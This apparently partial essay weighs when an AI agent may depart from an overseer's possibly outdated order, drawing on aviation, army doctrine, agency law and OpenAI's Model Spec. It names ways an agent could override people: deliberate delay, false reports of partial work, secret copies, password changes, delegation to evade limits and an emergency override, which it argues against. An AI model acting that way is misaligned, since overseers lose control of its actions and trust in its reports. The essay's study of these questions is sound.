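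Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts that the agent knows the principal would want, or that are material to the agent's work, unless this would break a superior duty to someone else. Once the engineer has heard about the disk and repeats a lawful order, section 8.09 again favours compliance.

These rules can also cover a technician whose own information is out of date. They depend on what the agent reasonably believed or should have concluded at the time, so a technician who holds off because of the log entry may have acted properly even if a colleague had already restored B. That defence would be weaker if the technician could have tested B in a second and didn't.

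A principal can be worse off when an agent knows something and doesn't pass it on than when neither of them knows it. In dealings with third parties, the law generally treats what an agent knows about its duties as known to the principal (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A US appeals court applied this idea in 2018 in *Dye v. Tamko Building Products* (American Law Institute, 2018). Homeowners had hired roofers, who ordered, opened and installed shingles whose packaging displayed the terms of purchase. The court held the homeowners to those terms, even though the roofers had opened the packages.

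Open Casebook discusses another case on the limits of implied authority, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*. A lawyer hired for tax and estate planning had signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form. The court found that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. Even a trusted adviser's permission to handle one part of a client's affairs didn't extend to another.

### How the three compare

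| | Aviation | US Army | Agency law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the departure? | Regulators, in advance and for every crew | The commander, through the stated intent | The principal, through their words and evident purpose |
| How fresh is the evidence? | About a second old | Whatever the subordinate can see on the spot | Whatever the agent has notice of, with no set age limit |
| Who answers for errors? | The pilot in command for averting a collision; employers for training and staffing | The commander, to whom the subordinate is accountable | The principal for authorised acts; employers for employees' wrongful acts at work; often the agent too |

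Aviation gives subordinates the strongest permission to act on newer information, but they have the freshest evidence and the fewest actions to choose from. The Army allows a much wider range of actions on less certain evidence, but gives that freedom to people whom commanders have trained and watched at work. The server agent has neither the fresh evidence nor the shared history, so agency law is the closest match for its position at 14:00, and under agency law it would hold and report.

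All of these institutions keep the people in charge responsible. Military commanders remain solely responsible for what their subordinates do with delegated authority. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* keeps the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. Employers can share the blame. After the Überlingen collision, the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

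An AI model fits poorly into this system because it has no personal liability. A pilot can lose a licence or die in the collision, and a careless human agent may have to pay damages. A model faces none of these consequences, so any caution it shows has to come from its training and the controls around it. According to Kleinberger (2011), a law textbook, a computer program cannot be a legal agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. The rules on authority and shared knowledge therefore don't apply to the server agent automatically, and the company that runs it can't treat it as an employee who disobeyed.

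A language model's reliability is also much harder to measure than that of TCAS, whose recommendations are limited enough for engineers to estimate how often they fail per flight hour. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) put the risk from two problems with version 7.0 at 2.7 collisions per 100 million flight hours, or about one every three years in European airspace. One problem had played a part at Überlingen, and the other led crews to mistakenly manoeuvre the wrong way. That rate was too high to tolerate, and version 7.1 addressed both problems. No comparable figure exists for how often a language model wrongly concludes that its overseer's information is out of date, and a figure measured on work with servers might not hold for work with invoices.

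Identical errors across many copies also occur outside AI. Every aircraft with TCAS version 7.0, for example, had the same faults. But a TCAS fault can only produce a bad instruction to climb or descend near another aircraft, and pilots may refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. A language model's shared mistakes can affect thousands of unrelated jobs, often with nobody present to reject them. An army can accept the risk of telling soldiers to act when in doubt partly because one soldier's misreading usually affects only one unit.

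## What should the AI say, and what if the person insists or cannot be reached?

Under agency law, a human technician in the server agent's position would hold and report. An AI agent isn't bound by that law, so its behaviour depends largely on how its developer has trained it. OpenAI has published a document, the Model Spec, describing how it wants its models to behave.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

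In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those of the developer who built the application, and then the user's. Tool results normally have no authority, so the server agent can treat the 11:30 log entry as evidence about server B, but not as an order to leave B alone.

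Several provisions affect an instruction that may rest on outdated facts:

- An instruction doesn't apply if the assistant suspects that it is mistaken, and the assistant should typically ignore instructions that don't apply.
- If the user may have mistyped or misremembered something, the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything potentially costly.
- The assistant may politely push back, as a conscientious employee would, but should respect the user's final decision.
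- The assistant must keep to the scope of action it has agreed with the user, even when a step outside that scope seems to be in the user's best interest. It has to tell the user and get approval first.

The rule about mistaken instructions is mostly compatible with the rule about scope, even though the first lets the agent depart from an order and the second allows no exceptions. As under agency law, the server agent could leave the traffic on server A if it suspected a mistake, but it couldn't send the traffic to server C.

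Failing to carry out an instruction can also break an agreement. An agent hired to run a nightly backup fails at its job if it skips a night over a suspicion about the disk. OpenAI also doesn't define how strong a suspicion has to be to justify not following an instruction. If a 10% doubt were enough, an agent could ignore a large share of its orders. It makes more sense to treat a suspicion as a reason to ask, which OpenAI already wants agents to do before costly actions.

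OpenAI's examples of mistakes are mostly slips in the message, such as a forgotten "not". The engineer, by contrast, means what they typed but may be wrong about the disk. Once they have read about the disk and repeated the order, the agent can no longer suppose that they meant something else, so their final decision should count.

One of OpenAI's examples does involve an outdated belief. A user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has since added steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The assistant should point out those steps and ask before making any changes. This case is easier than the server story because the steps look dangerous in themselves, while moving traffic to B looks routine.

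According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the document, on 18 August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include premises that used to be true. The update also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

A larger revision followed on 29 October. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage under which models should raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but should not treat a prediction of what the user would decide as a decision already made. So even if the server agent is sure that the engineer would choose C after hearing about the disk, it should tell the engineer about the disk instead of acting as if the engineer had already chosen it. It also couldn't have another agent redirect the traffic, because the new edition prohibits using delegation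 to get around restrictions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six of them on 596 short conversations, each built around one clause of the Spec. In one conversation, the developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. GPT-4o followed the Spec in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the other three models in 80% to 84%.

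These figures are a weak guide to how an agent would handle the order about B. The conversations were simple and text-only, and none tested an agent carrying out a task. The scores gave every clause equal weight, so a model could do well overall and still fail where mistakes are most harmful. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader, although people had checked the grading instructions against replies they had labelled. The tests date from March 2026, before both revisions and OpenAI's current models.

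*SpecEval* (2025), an outside check, suggests similar caution. It tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave and found inconsistencies of up to 20%. It also relied on language models as judges.

### What to put in a flag

If the agent can test B, it should do that before it writes anything. Should B return the site's pages, the agent can move the traffic and mention the new disk in its report. Suppose, however, that a firewall keeps the agent from reaching B. A good flag might read:

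> I haven't moved the traffic yet. The 09:00 report lists B as healthy, but the maintenance log shows that a technician put an empty disk in B at 11:30. Someone may have restored the data since then without logging it, and I can't reach B to check. If the disk is still empty, moving the traffic to B would cut visitors off from the site. Has anyone restored B since 11:30? If you don't know, I suggest leaving the traffic on A while you ask the technician. Is there any reason it has to move sooner?

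The agent begins the message by saying that the move hasn't happened. It identifies the assumption behind the order, gives the newer evidence with its source and time, and admits that its own information may be out of date. It also explains what could go wrong and proposes a next step. The last question gives the engineer a chance to mention something the agent doesn't know, such as a power cut at 14:15.

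A vaguer message would be "Some of your information may be out of date. Are you sure you want to proceed?" The engineer couldn't tell which information the agent meant, and the quickest reply would be "yes". The agent would then have permission to go ahead without knowing any more about B.

Saying "B is empty, so moving the traffic will take the site down" is more specific but may do more harm, because it presents a log entry from two and a half hours ago as the current state of the disk. If the engineer vaguely remembers hearing about a restoration, the agent could talk them out of a correct belief by sounding certain.

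A flag can be much shorter when little is at stake. If an overseer dictates a phone number that differs from the one in a newer contact list, the agent can put the dictated number in the draft and add one sentence about the difference. Writing a long flag for every small discrepancy would teach people to skip the flags that matter.

### If the person gives new facts

Suppose the engineer replies, "Sam restored it at 13:30." The agent should check whether this resolves its doubt. It does, because it concerns B's data and is more recent than the log entry. The engineer's word is enough for a move the agent can easily reverse, so the agent should move the traffic and watch for errors. It should also replace its note that B is empty with one recording the restoration, who reported it, and when. Otherwise it may raise the same objection an hour later.

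If the overseer replies, "It's fine, I checked the report," that adds nothing, because the agent already knew about the report. The agent can reasonably ask one follow-up question, such as "Is that the 09:00 report, or a newer one?"

The engineer might instead reply that A is about to lose power. This doesn't settle whether B has its data, but it makes waiting much more harmful. The agent can now suggest C, and the engineer can approve it.

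### If the person repeats the order without reasons

The engineer may reply, "Move it to B." The agent should first check that this is a response to the flag, since the engineer could have sent it before the flag arrived. If they have seen the flag, the repeated order is evidence that they know something the agent doesn't. Most people who learn that a disk was empty at 11:30 would want to check it, unless they already knew that someone had restored it.

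Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent thinks there is a 67% chance that the order rests on an outdated fact. If it does, there is a 10% chance that the engineer will read the flag and repeat the order without explanation. If it doesn't, the chance is 30%. When the engineer does this, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the order rests on an outdated fact to 0.067 ÷ (0.067 + 0.099), or about 40%. But if the engineer has dismissed twenty flags that day without reading them, the two chances are about equal, and the agent learns almost nothing from the repeated order.

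The agent should then carry out the order if it can undo the move. It can leave A running with its data intact, watch for errors from B, and be ready to switch back if the engineer agrees. OpenAI recommends similar precautions, such as trial runs and a record of how to reverse each step. The agent shouldn't argue the same point again, but errors from B would be new evidence that justifies raising the concern again.

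It also shouldn't dishonestly override the person's instruction by delaying on purpose, or by moving half the traffic and reporting that it has moved all of it.

The AI's record should include the order, the flag, the reply and the time of each. If the site goes down, the next engineer on duty will need to know that the disk is the likely cause.

Declining is easier to justify when the agent can't undo the step. Suppose the engineer tells the agent to wipe A, and A may hold the only copy of the site. The agent could offer to make a backup first, or ask the engineer to confirm that someone has seen the site's data on B since 11:30. That request is harder to answer without thinking than "Are you sure?" If the engineer refuses both and repeats the order, the agent could decline to do the wiping itself.

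An agent that declines to wipe A without overriding the engineer says immediately that it is declining, leaves A as it is, and doesn't stop the engineer from wiping A or giving the job to someone else. It doesn't change passwords, hide the command or make a secret copy. If only the agent has access to A, declining does override the engineer, because nobody else can do the job, so the agent should help the engineer get access.

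The Model Spec may not allow an OpenAI model this much discretion. OpenAI tells models not to refuse unless a rule in its ranking of instructions requires it. In the October 2025 edition, limiting irreversible side effects was a root rule, which would have given the agent some support for refusing. According to Mowshowitz, the new edition makes it a user-level rule, which a user can explicitly set aside. A company that doesn't want its last copy deleted on one person's word should therefore write a rule against such deletions at the developer level, which ranks above the user.

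### If nobody answers

If the engineer doesn't reply, they may agree, may not have seen the message, or may be on the phone to the technician. The agent shouldn't treat silence as approval for a new plan, such as using C. But the original order still stands, so the agent has to choose between waiting and carrying it out.

The agent should check that the message arrived, try another channel, and then contact someone else who is entitled to decide, such as the deputy on the duty rota. A colleague who is online may know about B's disk but have no authority over the traffic. The agent should record each attempt so that the engineer can later see why the order was late.

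Holding is the right choice as long as A stays up. Suppose the agent now learns from the power schedule that A will shut down at 14:15. The site will certainly go down if the agent keeps holding, but if it moves the traffic to B, the site will go down only if B is empty. So at 14:14 the agent should follow the order, even if it still thinks B is probably empty. The exception is if an empty B could do something worse than fail, such as accept customers' payments and lose their orders.

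Long tasks also need an end point. OpenAI requires every agreed scope to include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. This keeps an agent from working for days on a plan that nobody has looked at. But stopping isn't always safe. If the timer runs out halfway through a database transfer, neither server might have a complete copy. The agent should start only steps it can finish or undo in the time left.

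### Instructions whose author isn't there

A standing instruction can go out of date without anyone noticing. In January, an engineer writes, "If A fails, move the traffic to B." Months later, a technician's disk replacement makes this a bad plan, and A fails one night while the engineer is asleep. The engineer couldn't have foreseen the replacement in January, and hasn't misread a report or ignored a flag since.

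OpenAI tried to give models more guidance for such gaps in the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes one of the Spec's examples, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. Whoever set up the payments was presumably thinking of the usual account. The new details might be an ordinary update or a fraud, and asking does much less harm than paying a thief.

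The same reasoning applies to the January instruction. Its purpose is to keep the site running, so the agent should test B before using it. If B has no data, the agent should wake the engineer. Given that purpose, C is an obvious suggestion, but nobody has approved it, and the engineer may have left it out for a reason.

An agent can also go wrong by inventing standing instructions. If the engineer told it on Tuesday to skip a check, they may not want it to skip the check every day. According to Cornelißen, the October 2026 edition warns models not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

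People who write instructions can make them easier to apply after circumstances change. The January engineer could have written, "To keep the site up if A fails, move the traffic to B, provided B is serving the site's pages. Otherwise use C and call me. Review this in April." This states the purpose, the fact the plan depends on, a fallback and a review date. The agent can check the condition at night without guessing what the engineer would want. OpenAI similarly suggests recording an agent's scope in a structured form, with fields for the latest time and the maximum cost.

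### Should there be an exception for emergencies?

Suppose a hospital's nurses use the site to check patients' drug allergies. A fails, and the standing order is to move the traffic to B. The agent has just tested B and found it empty, while C is returning patient records. The engineer and the deputy don't answer. Switching to C takes one change, which anyone on duty can reverse.

The case for allowing an override here is that no reason for deferring seems to apply any longer. Nobody is available to give the agent newer facts. The evidence is seconds old, the harm could be fatal, and waiting would not limit it. The engineer loses no real choice, because they can switch back as soon as they return. Forbidding the change would protect their authority in a way they would almost certainly reject.

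The first argument against using C is that its data may be old. If C's copy is a month old, nurses may trust an allergy list that leaves out the newest patients and the latest test results, whereas a blank screen would send them to the paper charts. The engineer may have chosen B over C for this reason without writing it down. In that case, the agent would have checked that C works but not how old its data is.

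A single fault can also make the conditions for an emergency exception appear to be met. For example, a broken network cable could make B look empty, block the agent's messages, and make it appear that nobody is answering. The agent would then count one fault as three separate grounds for acting.

Letting an agent override its overseer in an emergency would also give anyone who wants it to misbehave a reason to invent an emergency. OpenAI tells models not to reinterpret higher-ranking rules even if a message claims, for example, that thousands of people will die otherwise.

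The case against an exception is stronger when the owner could have foreseen the emergency, because the owner can grant the authority in advance, as regulators did for pilots, and an agent that then uses C is following an instruction. In emergencies that nobody foresaw, a ban will sometimes stop an agent from preventing harm to people. But an exception would rely on the agent's judgement in the situations where people have had the least chance to test it, and with current models that seems more dangerous.

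A failed server is easy to foresee, so the hospital could tell the agent in advance to use C if B fails its test and nobody answers within two minutes, to show the date of C's records at the top of every page, and to keep calling.
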